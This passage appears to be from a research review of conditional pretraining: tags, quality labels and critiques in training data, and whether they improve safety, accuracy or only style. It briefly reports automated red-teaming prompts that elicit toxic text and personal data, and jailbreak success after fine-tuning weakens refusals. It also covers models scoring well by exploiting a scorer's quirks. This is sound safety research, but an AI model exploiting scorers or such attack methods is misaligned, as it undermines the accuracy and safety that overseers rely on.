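Korbak and colleagues also had another language model write prompts designed to draw out unwanted text. Over ten rounds, it received the most effective prompts so far as examples and wrote new ones. Conditional training still produced up to ten times less toxicity and personal information than standard training, but the amount kept rising without clearly levelling off. One of the most effective prompts for personal information was a list of five email addresses, perhaps because the obvious way to continue a list is to add to it. With conditional training, this prompt scored 0.058, worse than the 0.036 for the most effective prompts against the standard model, so a strong pattern in the prompt can evidently outweigh the tag.

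Other models trained without tags at first and used them only for the last half or the last tenth of the data. The final scores for personal information (lower is better) were 0.0013 with tags throughout, 0.0018 with tags in the last half, and 0.0023 with tags in the last tenth. The models that started late saw fewer tagged sentences. They also got worse for about 100 million tokens after the tags were introduced, which is a third of the shorter period of tagged training. The comparison is therefore good evidence for using tags over a long stretch of training, but weaker evidence that the beginning of training matters in particular.

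All of these scores come from the same detectors that assigned the tags, so a model could score well by learning a detector's quirks. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) had avoided this problem when testing a method that filters a model's output instead of its training data. It used one toxicity classifier to choose among the model's texts and a different one to evaluate the result.

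### Tidy code and correct code

PEP 8, the Python style guide, covers things like spacing and line length, which can change without affecting what a program does. The Python experiment is therefore a useful check on whether "good" comes to mean more than what the scorer measured. If the model had learned a broad idea of good code, the symbol should also have helped it write working programs.

Korbak and colleagues tested the models on HumanEval, a benchmark that runs a model's code to check whether it solves the problem. The conditionally trained model solved fewer problems than the standard model, although it started from the "good" symbol. The comparison is flawed because the researchers prevented the model from writing either symbol, while nearly every line of its training data began with one. The model therefore had to write code that looked unlike anything it had learned from. The models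 were also too small to program well. Still, the experiment gives no sign that tagging code for tidiness taught the model anything about correctness.

Toxicity and personal information are not quite matters of style, since an insult changes what a sentence says. But the tools that score them, Detoxify and Scrubadub, use only the text. Scrubadub flags a phone number by its format, whether or not anyone has that number, and Detoxify has no access to evidence about the claims in a comment. Success on these tasks shows that a model can learn a property visible in the text, whereas the truth of a claim usually depends on something outside it.

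In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) put ordinary sentences such as "This is a non-toxic post" in front of some of the training text. They then prompted their models with the start of a sentence about what a woman asserted about African Americans. The standard model completed it with a racist insult. The tagged model, given the non-toxic label, had her assert that African Americans in Philadelphia had been treated as equals in voting rights. This avoids the insult but is historically false, since Pennsylvania barred Black men from voting between 1838 and 1870. The prompt puts the word "facts" in quotation marks, so a false assertion may even fit the context. A toxicity score would be the same whether the assertion was true or false.

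### When the scorer rewards credible-sounding text

Suppose that a developer wants accuracy and builds a scorer that favors confident, detailed prose. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a claim in "good" text is true are

P(true | good) / P(false | good) = P(true) / P(false) × P(good | true) / P(good | false)

The tag raises accuracy only if the last fraction is above 1, meaning that true claims get the "good" tag more often than false ones. The table shows three cases in which 60 percent of claims are true.

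| True claims tagged good | False claims tagged good | Share of good-tagged claims that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 71% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 50% | 80% | 48% |

The first case might hold for chemistry, if people who write detailed explanations usually know the subject. The last might hold for a disputed medical question, where careful writers hedge and sellers of miracle cures don't. In that case, a model that imitated the good-tagged text perfectly would be less accurate with the tag than without it. If the developer evaluated the model with the same scorer, all three cases would look like successes, because the model would write confident, detailed prose in each.

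Conditional training limits the damage in one respect, because the model imitates training text that scored well. A method that searches for the highest possible score could instead find text that sounds more credible than anything a person wrote. The bias in the good-tagged text therefore roughly determines how far the model's accuracy will fall.

A scorer can also use facts learned in its own training. A large language model grading the sentence about Sydney would probably detect the error this way, and developers who use such models to produce graded quality labels rely on this. But the same model could not check a rare fact from the sentence alone, so its grade would depend on how the sentence sounds.

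Even capable scorers sometimes react to wording. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried several language models as graders of dangerous content, on a scale from 0 (safe) to 5. One gave a 4 to an article about homemade robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure, because the article opened with a joke about the Earth ending in a ball of fire. Another gave a 3 to a forecast of drier summers in a Canadian valley, citing "Financial Advice and Harmful Activity". Maini and colleagues chose different models for the final grades and used the higher of two scorers' grades for each document, accepting more false alarms to miss less harmful text.

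### Harmfulness tags and a search that avoids them

*Safety Pretraining* uses its tag differently from Korbak and colleagues, inserting a symbol that means "potentially unsafe content" at random positions in passages graded unsafe. The insertions amount to 5 percent of a passage's length. Because the symbol can appear anywhere in unsafe text and never appears in safe text, the model learns to predict it from the preceding words, and the probability it assigns to the symbol at any point works as an estimate of how harmful the text is.

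Users don't supply this warning symbol to the model. A procedure called Safe Beam Search uses the model's predictions of the symbol to filter text during generation. Ordinary beam search extends several candidate texts in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. Safe Beam Search first discards the half of the candidates that the warning symbol is most likely to follow, then keeps the most probable of the rest.

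Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and changed the training data in several other ways. They had a language model rewrite risky passages with added context, turned the most harmful ones into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and wrote educational texts about why such requests are wrong. They then gave all the models the same kind of assistant training, including practice in refusing harmful requests. Attacks on the models rarely succeeded after this training. The models differed once the researchers fine-tuned them on harmless arithmetic problems, which weakened the refusals. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests.

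| Pretraining data | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a grade of 0 | 43.8% |
| … plus rewritten risky text | 33.6% |
| … plus refusals | 25.1% |
| … plus moral education | 20.0% |
| … plus harmfulness tags and Safe Beam Search | 8.4% |

The last step accounts for 11.6 of the 30.4 points between the first row and the last. The rewritten text, refusals and moral education account for the rest, and more than make up for the rise caused by filtering. These shares depend on the order in which the researchers added the changes. The last row also introduces the tags and the search together, so it shows what a tag can do when the software that generates the text also uses it, not the effect of training with tags alone.

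A model trained with the tags only during its training as an assistant had a success rate of about 30 percent, nearly four times as high. Maini and colleagues conclude that the tags have to be there from pretraining. But they describe this model's pretraining as standard, so it apparently also lacked the rewritten text and the refusals, and the late tags can't explain the whole difference.

A follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), gives better evidence about timing. The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced the tags and other changes at the start, after 20 percent of training, after 60 percent, or never. Each model saw only safe text until the changes began. With Safe Beam Search, the models that had the changes from the start were the safest in the main tests, but with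 ordinary sampling, starting after 20 or 60 percent usually worked better. Starting later also made Safe Beam Search more robust against prompts that an algorithm had optimized to break the model. Models that started earlier had also seen more of the altered text, though safety didn't rise steadily with the amount.

Sam and colleagues also trained probes on the models' internal activations and found that tags used from the start gave the clearest separation between safe and unsafe text. The tags had therefore changed how the model represented the text, not only which words it preferred. But the labels for this test came from GPT-4o-mini, which had also produced the grades used to build the researchers' scoring system. The probes show that the model had learned GPT-4o-mini's distinction between safe and unsafe text, including any consistent mistakes.

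None of this training was meant to make answers more accurate, and the factual results are mixed. In Maini and colleagues' experiments, the score on a trivia benchmark fell from 35.2 with ordinary web text to 33.3 with all the changes except the tags. The rewriting can lose facts. One original page described a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The rewritten version is a conversation between a parent and a child, and the part Maini and colleagues print mentions neither the year nor the town.

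### Tagging or filtering

The argument for tagging text as bad, rather than deleting it, is that the model can still learn facts and language from the text and can also learn to recognize what it should avoid.

Prabhumoye and colleagues tested both approaches. For filtering, they replaced the 4 percent of text samples with the highest toxicity scores with harmless ones. They measured how often a model wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts at the same prompt. Filtering reduced this by 17 percent on average, and tagging in words reduced it by 61 percent. In a larger model with 8.3 billion parameters, the reductions were 20 and 70 percent. Most of tagging's benefit depended on putting the non-toxic label before the prompt. Without the label, the average reduction was 54 percentage points smaller, so the model's ordinary writing had changed little.

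In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) retested the method in models with about 1 billion parameters and got a less consistent result. On prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about minority groups, the tags written in words cut the average toxicity score from 41.4 to 19.0 out of 100. On RealToxicityPrompts, which Prabhumoye and colleagues had used, the score fell only from 31.2 to 30.1. One possible reason is that the web text in this experiment was already fairly clean, which would have left few toxic passages to label.

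In their main experiment, Li and colleagues tested whether bad text is itself useful in training. They added untagged posts from 4chan, the anonymous message board, to a clean corpus. When 4chan made up 10 percent of the data, the model's toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts rose to 46.1. They then steered the models by shifting their internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity. Even weak steering lowered the 4chan model's score to 20.1, compared with 24.8 for the model trained on clean text and steered the same way, and the two models predicted ordinary text almost equally well. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model scored 16.3 after weak steering and the clean model scored 36.3. Training on 4chan seems to have given the model a clearer representation of toxicity, which made toxicity easier to suppress. The benefit shrank when 4chan made up more than 10 percent of the data.

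Filtering can also weaken a model's other abilities, though how much depends on the method. *Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), based on 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, found a trade-off between benchmark scores and the risk of toxic output. When Prabhumoye and colleagues removed toxic documents without replacing them, their model became 8 percent worse at detecting social bias and 1 percent worse on general benchmarks. When they replaced the toxic samples with clean text, neither result got worse. The evidence on factual knowledge conflicts. Sam and colleagues' model trained only on safe text scored 6.0 on trivia, while the model that had the rewritten and tagged text from the start scored 12.7. But in the earlier experiments of Maini and colleagues, the model trained only on the safest text did slightly better than those that also had the rewritten text.

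The objection to tagging is that a model which learns what bad text looks like also learns to produce it. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that their toxic label would make the model write toxic text. The label is an ordinary English sentence, so any user could type it. A special symbol is safer when a company runs the model itself, because it can remove the symbol from users' prompts and block it in the output. But anyone who downloads the model's parameters can undo both protections.

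Google used control tokens for toxicity in PaLM 2, a commercial model from 2023. According to *Dolma* (2024), a paper on an open training corpus that also reviews what developers disclose, Google identified toxic text with an automatic classifier, but its technical report omits the threshold and the length of text scored, and does not give enough detail about the control tokens. Korbak and colleagues add that the tokens appeared in only a fraction of the pretraining data and worked well. Google advertised the model's "built-in control over toxic generation" on its product page. PaLM 2 shows that a large developer found the technique practical, but its tokens addressed toxicity, the same visible property as in the small experiments.

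Whether tagging or filtering is better depends on the kind of harm. If the information itself is dangerous, such as instructions for making a weapon, tagging leaves it in the model for anyone who can get around the protections. Tagging is better for insults, because a model needs examples to recognize them and few people need a model's help to write one. A model also needs examples of common misconceptions. One that has never read the claim that vaccines cause autism will be worse at recognizing and correcting it, and in the experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues, a model trained only on true statements never learned to separate true from false. But to tag misconceptions, a developer would need a scorer that can identify them even when they are well written.

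## Do graded quality labels improve correctness or presentation?

Graded labels have raised models' scores on mathematics and programming tests, partly because the models get more answers right and partly because they write the answers differently. The main evidence comes from Cui and colleagues, who labeled each document from [low] to [high] according to a judge's overall mark. The judge had instructions to consider five qualities, including accuracy, which the scorers behind the good/bad tags had no instructions to consider.

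In one experiment, researchers trained two 7.5-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same mixture of roughly 106 billion tokens. For one model, they labeled documents from two collections of mathematics and code, which made up about 22 percent of the training text. This model also received a label before each test question.

| Benchmark | Standard training | Training with labels |
|---|---|---|
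| GSM8K (school word problems) | 35.8 | 50.2 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 32.8 | 37.7 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 50.2 | 58.4 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam) | 40.4 | 42.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam) | 19.6 | 24.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 58.1 | 56.1 |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 65.6 | 65.8 |
| Average | 43.1 | 48.7 |

The four mathematics and programming tests account for almost nine-tenths of the total gain. Scores on the two general exams rose by less, and the science score fell by 2 points.

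### The label has to be in the prompt

Cui and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a model that had already trained on 95 billion tokens without labels. With no label in the prompt, the model trained with labels averaged 46.8, the same as the standard model. It averaged 46.6 with [low], 51.7 with [high] and 53.1 with [medium-high]. Training with labels taught the model to answer differently when the prompt included a label, but didn't improve its average score without one. This fits the earlier finding that coarse quality scores brought no gain to models tested without them.

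The published averages use whichever label scored best on the benchmarks, which favors the method. Cui and colleagues made the comparison fairer by giving the standard model the same search, trying every label and no label, although that model probably benefits less because it never saw the labels in training. With [high], the label most users would pick, the model trained on labels still beat the standard one by 4.9 points on average, so the search can't explain most of the gain.

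### Right answers in mathematics

The scores for each label give a better idea of what the labels taught. The two mathematics columns below come from a model that Cui and colleagues trained further on mathematics alone, and the other two from the model they trained further on the mixture.

| Label in the prompt | GSM8K | MATH | MBPP (function name supplied) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, after the same search | 43.9 | 38.9 | 52.5 | 48.9 |
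| None | 48.2 | 35.2 | 52.1 | 49.2 |
| [low] | 28.7 | 34.4 | 61.5 | 48.7 |
| [medium-low] | 48.5 | 43.5 | 61.5 | 49.7 |
| [medium] | 52.1 | 45.1 | 61.3 | 50.7 |
| [medium-high] | 49.1 | 49.0 | 59.9 | 50.8 |
| [high] | 49.4 | 48.5 | 59.4 | 51.0 |

The label affects how often the model gets the right answer. On GSM8K, the model scored 19.5 points lower with the [low] label than with no label. The test has 1,319 questions, so each score has a sampling error of about 1.4 points. That could explain the differences among the top four labels, but it is too small to explain the drop with [low]. On MATH, [low] made almost no difference, while [medium-high] raised the score by 13.8 points.

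The quality label may affect accuracy by changing how the model presents its solutions. The judge's criteria for educational value include clear reasoning, "often step-by-step", and language models solve more word problems when they write out the steps. With the [low] label, the model may have skipped steps and so made more mistakes. It may also have stated some correct answers in a form that the automatic grader missed. Cui and colleagues analyzed the errors in the model's code but not in its mathematics, so their results can't separate these explanations from a direct effect on accuracy.

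A simple test could. Researchers could write two solutions to each problem with the same layout and length, one of them containing an arithmetic slip, and calculate

Δ(label) = log p(correct solution | problem, label) − log p(faulty solution | problem, label)

If Δ were larger with [high] than with [low], the label would have taught the model something about correctness that layout can't explain.

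The form of the answer varies less on MMLU, because the model only chooses among given options. Scores ranged from 48.7 with [low] to 51.0 with [high]. This small effect is consistent with the labels mostly changing how a model writes, but it could also be small because the labeled documents were all mathematics and code, or because a count of correct choices can miss a change in the model's confidence.

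Scores on individual benchmarks also depend heavily on which documents carry the labels. In one version of the mixture experiment, Cui and colleagues labeled every document, including GSM8K's own training problems, and the model scored 68.5 on GSM8K and 39.8 on MATH. When they labeled only the two collections of mathematics and code, it scored 41.2 on GSM8K and 51.6 on MATH. The averages over all eight benchmarks were nearly equal, at 53.2 and 53.1. Cui and colleagues think the GSM8K score was high in the first case because the model had been trained on very similar questions with labels in front of them. If so, part of a label's effect comes from its association with the kind of document it preceded in training, as it would with a web address.

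Labels can also limit damage from further training without adding much skill. A 12-billion-parameter model that had trained on 18 trillion tokens scored 92.1 on GSM8K. After further training on the mathematics collection, its score fell to 78.3 without labels and to 87.5 with them. But a copy that had trained on only 12 trillion tokens improved on MATH, from 56.7 to 60.0 without labels and to 66.9 with them.

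Weaker documents were still useful when labeled. When Cui and colleagues trained a model only on mathematics documents with the top grade, its scores eventually fell, while adding documents with the next two grades improved them. But every document in this comparison carried its label, and the small top-grade set was repeated more often, so the result may reflect the value of extra text more than the effect of labels.

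### Better names and failed programs

Each MBPP task describes a short program and gives an example test that the program must pass. The test calls a function by a particular name, such as find_Volume. When Cui and colleagues first ran this benchmark on the model trained on the mixture, it scored 49.6 with no label and 21.8 with [high]. This drop was larger than any decline in the model's programming ability because, with [high], the model changed the function's name in 58.3 percent of its programs, compared with 3.9 percent without a label. For example, it might write calculate_triangular_prism_volume instead of find_Volume, and the test would fail because it couldn't find the function.

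Only 2.4 percent of the renamed programs passed. Of those with the expected name, 53.9 percent passed, slightly more than the 50.3 percent without a label. Some of the new names were better than the originals. For example, MBPP uses the name is_octagonal for a function that returns the nth octagonal number, and the model renamed it calculate_nth_octagonal_number. A programmer would probably prefer the new name, so here better presentation made a correct program fail.

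Cui and colleagues fixed the problem by adding the first line of the function, including its name, to the prompt, which produced the MBPP scores in the table above. Every label now helped, by 7 to 9 points, but [low] helped slightly more than [high]. If the grade had taught the model which programs are correct, [high] should have helped more.

A likely explanation is that the labels also indicate a document's source. In this experiment, only documents from the two collections of mathematics and code began with a label, so even [low] steers the model toward writing like those collections. The grade itself must also have had an effect on GSM8K, where [low] did much worse than no label.

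Another experiment, in which the model trained further on code alone, shows what changed in the programs. Cui and colleagues sorted the results on the corrected version of MBPP by type of error:

| Label in the prompt | Passed | Ran but gave a wrong result | Used an undefined name | Failed to import a library | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 29.9% | 12.5% | 5.8% | 1,429 |
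| [low] | 58.5% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 6.3% | 898 |
| [medium-low] | 60.5% | 31.6% | 0.8% | 4.1% | 915 |
| [medium] | 59.6% | 30.7% | 0.8% | 5.4% | 1,069 |
| [medium-high] | 56.6% | 30.4% | 0.9% | 8.3% | 1,234 |
| [high] | 50.3% | 28.5% | 4.5% | 11.7% | 1,474 |

The share of programs with wrong results hardly changed. With [medium-low], 12.7 percentage points more programs passed than without a label, and undefined names fell by 11.7 points. Undefined names crash the program, so reducing them did make the code more correct, but the labels did little to improve the solutions themselves. Among programs that either passed or gave a wrong result, 62 percent passed without a label and 64 to 66 percent with one. On HumanEval, the corresponding shares were 47 percent without a label and 44 to 50 percent with one.

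The [high] label also made the model write longer programs and import more outside libraries, which the test environment didn't have. Some of these programs might have worked with the libraries installed. With the label, the model scored 36.0 on HumanEval and 50.3 on MBPP, barely above the standard model's 35.6 and 49.6.

Only about 3.5 percent of the code collection had the top grade. Cui and colleagues describe this part as more templated and narrower in style than the rest, and they suggest that their general-purpose instructions led the judge to rate conventional code as good code.

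### Written critiques

A critique can state what is good or bad about a text, which a single label cannot. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, give the example of an answer that is "redundant but correct" and another that is compact but full of typos. A scorer might give both 0.8, but with the critiques, a model could learn to tell the two kinds of answer apart.

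Luo and colleagues trained models on answers paired with critiques, and matched or beat standard methods that use numerical rewards. They also give a formula for what such a model learns. Leaving out the question being answered, it is

p(answer | critique) ∝ p(answer) × p(critique | answer)

The first factor is how likely the original model was to write the answer, and the second is how likely the judge was to respond with that critique. Asking for an accurate answer therefore favors answers the judge would call accurate, including any confident mistakes it tends to praise. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that models trained on critiques may learn to follow them even when the critiques are wrong.

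When Cui and colleagues replaced the labels in the mixture experiment with critiques, the average rose from 53.1 to 55.7. Most of the increase came from GSM8K, which rose from 41.2 to 59.5, while MATH fell from 51.6 to 46.5. But the best prompt was also chosen from 50 critiques instead of five labels. This wider search raised the average of the standard model, which had never trained on critiques, from 46.8 to 49.6, and its MATH score from 39.6 to 48.7. Compared with the standard model given the same search, training with critiques gained 6.1 points and training with labels gained 6.3. This comparison therefore doesn't show that the model learned more from critiques than from labels, though critiques may well carry more information.

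Critiques would let researchers ask a model for accuracy and polish separately. The list of 50 critiques includes "Flawless accuracy and deep expertise" and "A masterclass in technical documentation". It would be good evidence that the model had learned the difference if the first produced more correct answers and the second only produced tidier ones. Cui and colleagues don't make this comparison because they report scores only for the best critiques.

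### What quality scorers measure

The formula from Luo and colleagues applies to any quality tag, so we need to know what raises a text's score. Most automatic scorers for web text were built to choose training data, not to check facts.

An early example is the filter for OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), which favored web pages that resembled Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) rebuilt the filter and ran it on about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets they rate as unreliable. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly. In opinion articles from school newspapers, by contrast, doubling the length raised the score by about 9 percentage points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by about 5. An article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored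 35 points higher than one about food.

This insensitivity to facts follows from how such a filter works. An ideal classifier of this kind gives a document x the score

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref(x) is the probability of the document in the reference collection and p_web(x) its probability in ordinary web text. Accuracy affects the score only if it makes a document more typical of the reference collection. A false article in the style of a newspaper can score as well as a true one.

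In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained models on the web pages that such classifiers scored highest. Stricter selection generally raised benchmark scores but often made the models worse at predicting the reference text itself. The paper concludes that the filters mainly remove bad text and match the training data to the benchmarks, and that the "quality" they measure is close to similarity of style or subject. Higher benchmark scores after filtering therefore don't show that a classifier can recognize accurate text.

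Llama-3-70B produced the training grades for the scorer behind FineWeb-Edu, the collection used in several of the web-address experiments. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), it graded 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality, and a small classifier then learned to predict those grades. The classifier can score trillions of tokens with far less compute than Llama-3-70B would need, but it has much less knowledge to use in detecting errors such as a wrong date.

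Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much presentation affects quality scores by having a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia. The model was told to keep the information and change only the form. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores from two other classifiers rose by about 0.4 points. The FineWeb-Edu filter would have rejected 6 to 7 percent of the pages before the rewriting but accepted them afterward. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas.

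Better organization can make a page more useful to a learner, so giving it a higher educational score isn't necessarily a mistake. But a model could then learn to produce high-scoring text by improving only the form. The language model that supplied the grades is also part of the problem. On 100 pages, human raters using the same instructions gave scores an average of 0.77 points lower than a similar model did. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz chose those pages because rewriting had changed their scores the most, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary pages.

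Large language models can detect factual errors, though not always dependably. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) gave six judges detailed grading instructions, and factual errors caused one of the sharpest drops in their scores. Most judges also gave slightly lower scores to long-winded answers, so they were not simply rewarding length. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) added increasing numbers of errors to correct answers and found that judges' scores tracked the errors less reliably than more explicit checking methods did. Cui and colleagues do not report testing how many errors their judge missed.

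Quality can also be defined by how much a model learns from the text. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, compared four simple measures of prompt-response training examples. The ratio of response length to prompt length best predicted whether an example was useful. They ran each test only once, on small samples of two datasets, but the result held for two models. None of the four measures checks whether a response is correct, so a label based on the best one could speed up training without teaching the model anything about accuracy.

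### One mark for accuracy and polish

Even when a judge considers accuracy, a model can learn less about it from a label that also reflects other qualities. Cui and colleagues had the judge mark five qualities and then choose an overall mark, with no fixed weights. If the judge took a plain average, a document full of errors that scored 1 for facts and 5 for the other four qualities would average 4.2, only 0.8 points below a perfect score, and get the label [medium-high].

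The mark for facts depends on their number and obscurity as well as their accuracy. A geometry lesson explains that "If I live in Los Angeles, then I live in California" is true, while its converse is false. The judge noted that the lesson was correct but gave it only 3 for facts, because they are common knowledge, and 3 overall, so its label would be [medium]. The algebra exercise with the missing denominator got 5 for facts and 4 overall, so its label would be [medium-high]. Training on these two documents could teach a model to associate higher labels with specialized detail rather than correctness.

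The algebra example also shows how a quality label could discourage honesty. The exercise begins by describing the expression as "likely the fraction" that follows. That doubt was justified because the denominator was missing, but the judge took a mark off for writing style because the phrase introduced "unnecessary uncertainty".

Separate labels for separate qualities would address part of the problem. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single score hides important differences, such as when a document has high educational value but heavy commercial bias. Its models describe each document by 18 properties, including completeness, writing quality, information density, reasoning depth and commercial bias. Factual accuracy is not one of the 18, so a developer who used them all as tags could ask a model for well-written text without marketing but could not ask for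 true text.

In fine-tuning experiments, Cui and colleagues tested a judge that put correctness first. It compared two worked solutions at a time and was told to verify the final answers before considering the quality of the reasoning, efficiency and difficulty. On one dataset, the average over 12 benchmarks was 43.7 with standard training, 45.4 with the original labels and 46.1 with labels from this judge. The average on mathematics was 52.9 with either set of labels, so the stricter instructions brought no further gain where answers are easiest to check. The original judge graded single documents rather than comparing pairs, so it is hard to attribute the overall improvement to the emphasis on correctness.

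None of the benchmarks in these experiments measures honesty or calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy). On GSM8K, "I don't know" gets the same zero as a confident wrong answer. If the [high] label made a model express doubt less often, the change would not show up in these scores.

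## Do models learn more from text whose tag marks it as useful?

In small, controlled experiments, models do learn more from text tagged as useful. A special token in front of the useful part of the training text let models store about ten times as much of that part, and a source's record in earlier training affected how much a model relied on its new claims. But these experiments counted a text as useful if it helped to predict other text, which it can do without being true. In a test with more realistic documents, how credible the sources seemed had little effect.

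### Biographies among junk

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on short biographies of made-up people. One begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and then gives her home town, university, field of study, employer and place of work. Each kind of fact has 50 sentence templates, and the order of the sentences varies, so a person's biography is rarely worded the same way twice.

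Because the facts are random, it is possible to calculate how much information a biography contains. There are 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 towns, 300 universities, 100 fields of study, 263 employers and 2 pronouns. The place of work follows from the employer, so it adds nothing. The number of bits needed to pick out one combination is

log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 × 2) ≈ 47.6

A model's knowledge capacity is the number of bits it has stored per parameter, estimated from how well it predicts the facts. Capacity reached about 2 bits per parameter after about 1,000 exposures, or encounters with each fact. At that capacity, a model with 100 million parameters could hold the biographies of roughly 4 million people. After 100 exposures, capacity was about 1 bit per parameter.

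Allen-Zhu and Li then made seven eighths of the training tokens junk biographies, written from the same templates as the useful ones. The junk biographies drew on a pool of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared once or twice or not at all. The table shows how much the models stored about the people in the useful biographies.

| Exposures to each useful fact | Rest of the training text | Capacity compared with 100 exposures and no junk |
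|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 1 |
| 100 | Junk | as low as 1/20 |
| 300 | Junk | about 1/3 |
| 600 | Junk | about 2/3 |
| 1,000 | Junk | about 3/4 |
| 100 | Junk, with a special token before the useful text | about 1/2 |
| 300 | Junk, with a special token before the useful text | about 1 |
| 100 | Biographies of the same 1,000 people, over and over | about 1 |

Junk lowered the capacity by a factor of up to 20, even though the models saw the useful biographies as often as before. The last row shows that the drop comes from the variety of the other text, not its amount. A model soon learns 1,000 repeated biographies and then has little left to learn from them. When the junk covers 100 million people, nearly every biography is new, and training on it pushes the model to store facts that will probably never come up again.

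The special token probably helps because it marks which biographies are useful to memorize. Storing a biography that starts with the token lowers the loss the next time that person appears, while storing any other biography brings almost no benefit. The models learned what the token signaled from the training data alone. Even with the token, a model needed three times as many exposures to match 100 exposures without junk and, counting the junk, 24 times as much text.

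Tagging the junk instead of the useful text also worked, so the token only has to separate the two kinds of text. Similarly, random strings worked as well as real web addresses in pretraining.

The useful and junk biographies differed only in how often their facts came up again. They had the same format, so style can't explain the gain. Truth can't explain it either, because all the people were invented and the junk didn't contradict the useful biographies. On the real web, a fact that many pages repeat is often true, but thousands of pages may also copy a false rumor, while a correct entry in a parish register may appear only once. A model that had learned only to prioritize facts that recur would prioritize the rumor over the correct entry.

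Allen-Zhu and Li also argue that if every document carried its domain name, models would discover on their own which domains are rich in knowledge and learn from those first. Their evidence comes from an experiment in which one token marked all of the useful text, an eighth of the total, and nothing else. Real domains mix useful and useless pages, and many have only a few pages, so a model would have much weaker evidence about how useful each domain is.

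### Two random tags with different records

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' alias experiment, described in the first section, comes closer to testing reliability because one of its tags marks statements that conflict with other text. The data cover 4,000 famous people, with six questions about each, on gender, date of birth, date of death, region, occupation and nationality. A definition might read "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is the random tag and "xyz" is the alias. The table calls the tags A, B and C.

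| Stage | Tag | Example | Questions about the alias in training | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | xyz is Cleopatra | The answers fit Cleopatra (xyz was a queen) | 1,000 |
| First | B | abc is Socrates | The answers don't fit Socrates (abc lived in the UK) | 1,000 |
| Second | A | bgn is Darwin | None | 320 |
| Second | B | qwe is Curie | None | 320 |
| Second | C (new) | Another new alias | None | 320 |

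In the first stage, the model trained on definitions and questions as separate texts. The researchers replaced exact dates with decades or centuries, since a birth date of 20 July 356 BC would identify Alexander the Great without any definition. They also held back one of the six questions about each person. The model answered this question better when the alias had a tag A definition than when it had none, so it had combined information from separate texts. It did slightly worse with a tag B definition than with none. The other five answers contradicted the tag B definitions, so an ideal reader would have ignored these definitions, but the model still absorbed them to some extent.

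The second stage contained only correct definitions and no questions, so relying on tag A more than on tag B could not lower the loss. The model still answered more accurately about the new aliases that tag A had introduced. In the paper's illustration, the model answers that qwe was a king, although it would have answered that qwe was a scientist if it had fully learned the definition.

The first stage had therefore changed how the model learned from later text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and it is implicit here because training used only ordinary next-token prediction. Style can't explain the result because the tags were random.

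### When the effect appears

Among Pythia models of different sizes, the effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size, probably because larger models have learned more about the people. A model that hasn't learned where Socrates lived can't detect that tag B's definition conflicts with the answers. Similarly, in the earlier calculation, a source's record was of little use to a model that couldn't identify the true version of a claim. The effect also appeared in Llama-2-7B and in the larger models of another family, GPT-Neo. On a harder dataset about films and books, only the largest GPT-Neo model showed it.

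A model can learn more from text tagged as useful even without real-world knowledge. In a simpler version of the experiment, each alias stood for a number from 0 to 99, and the questions asked whether that number was in a list of eight. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained very small models on this task from scratch and found a weak but statistically clear effect over 50 runs. When they gave the models more practice questions about each alias, accuracy rose to about 99 percent and the definitions stopped making a difference. A tag's record of marking useful text evidently matters only when the tagged text contains something the model couldn't easily learn elsewhere.

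The effect also depended on word order and was strongest when the definition ended with the person's name. When the name came before the alias, the model did very poorly on the questions, and the tags generally made no difference. This is an instance of the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". When the tag followed both the alias and the name, the effect was weaker on questions about the person's life and absent on direct questions about whom the alias stood for. The model has already predicted the name by the time it processes a tag in that position.

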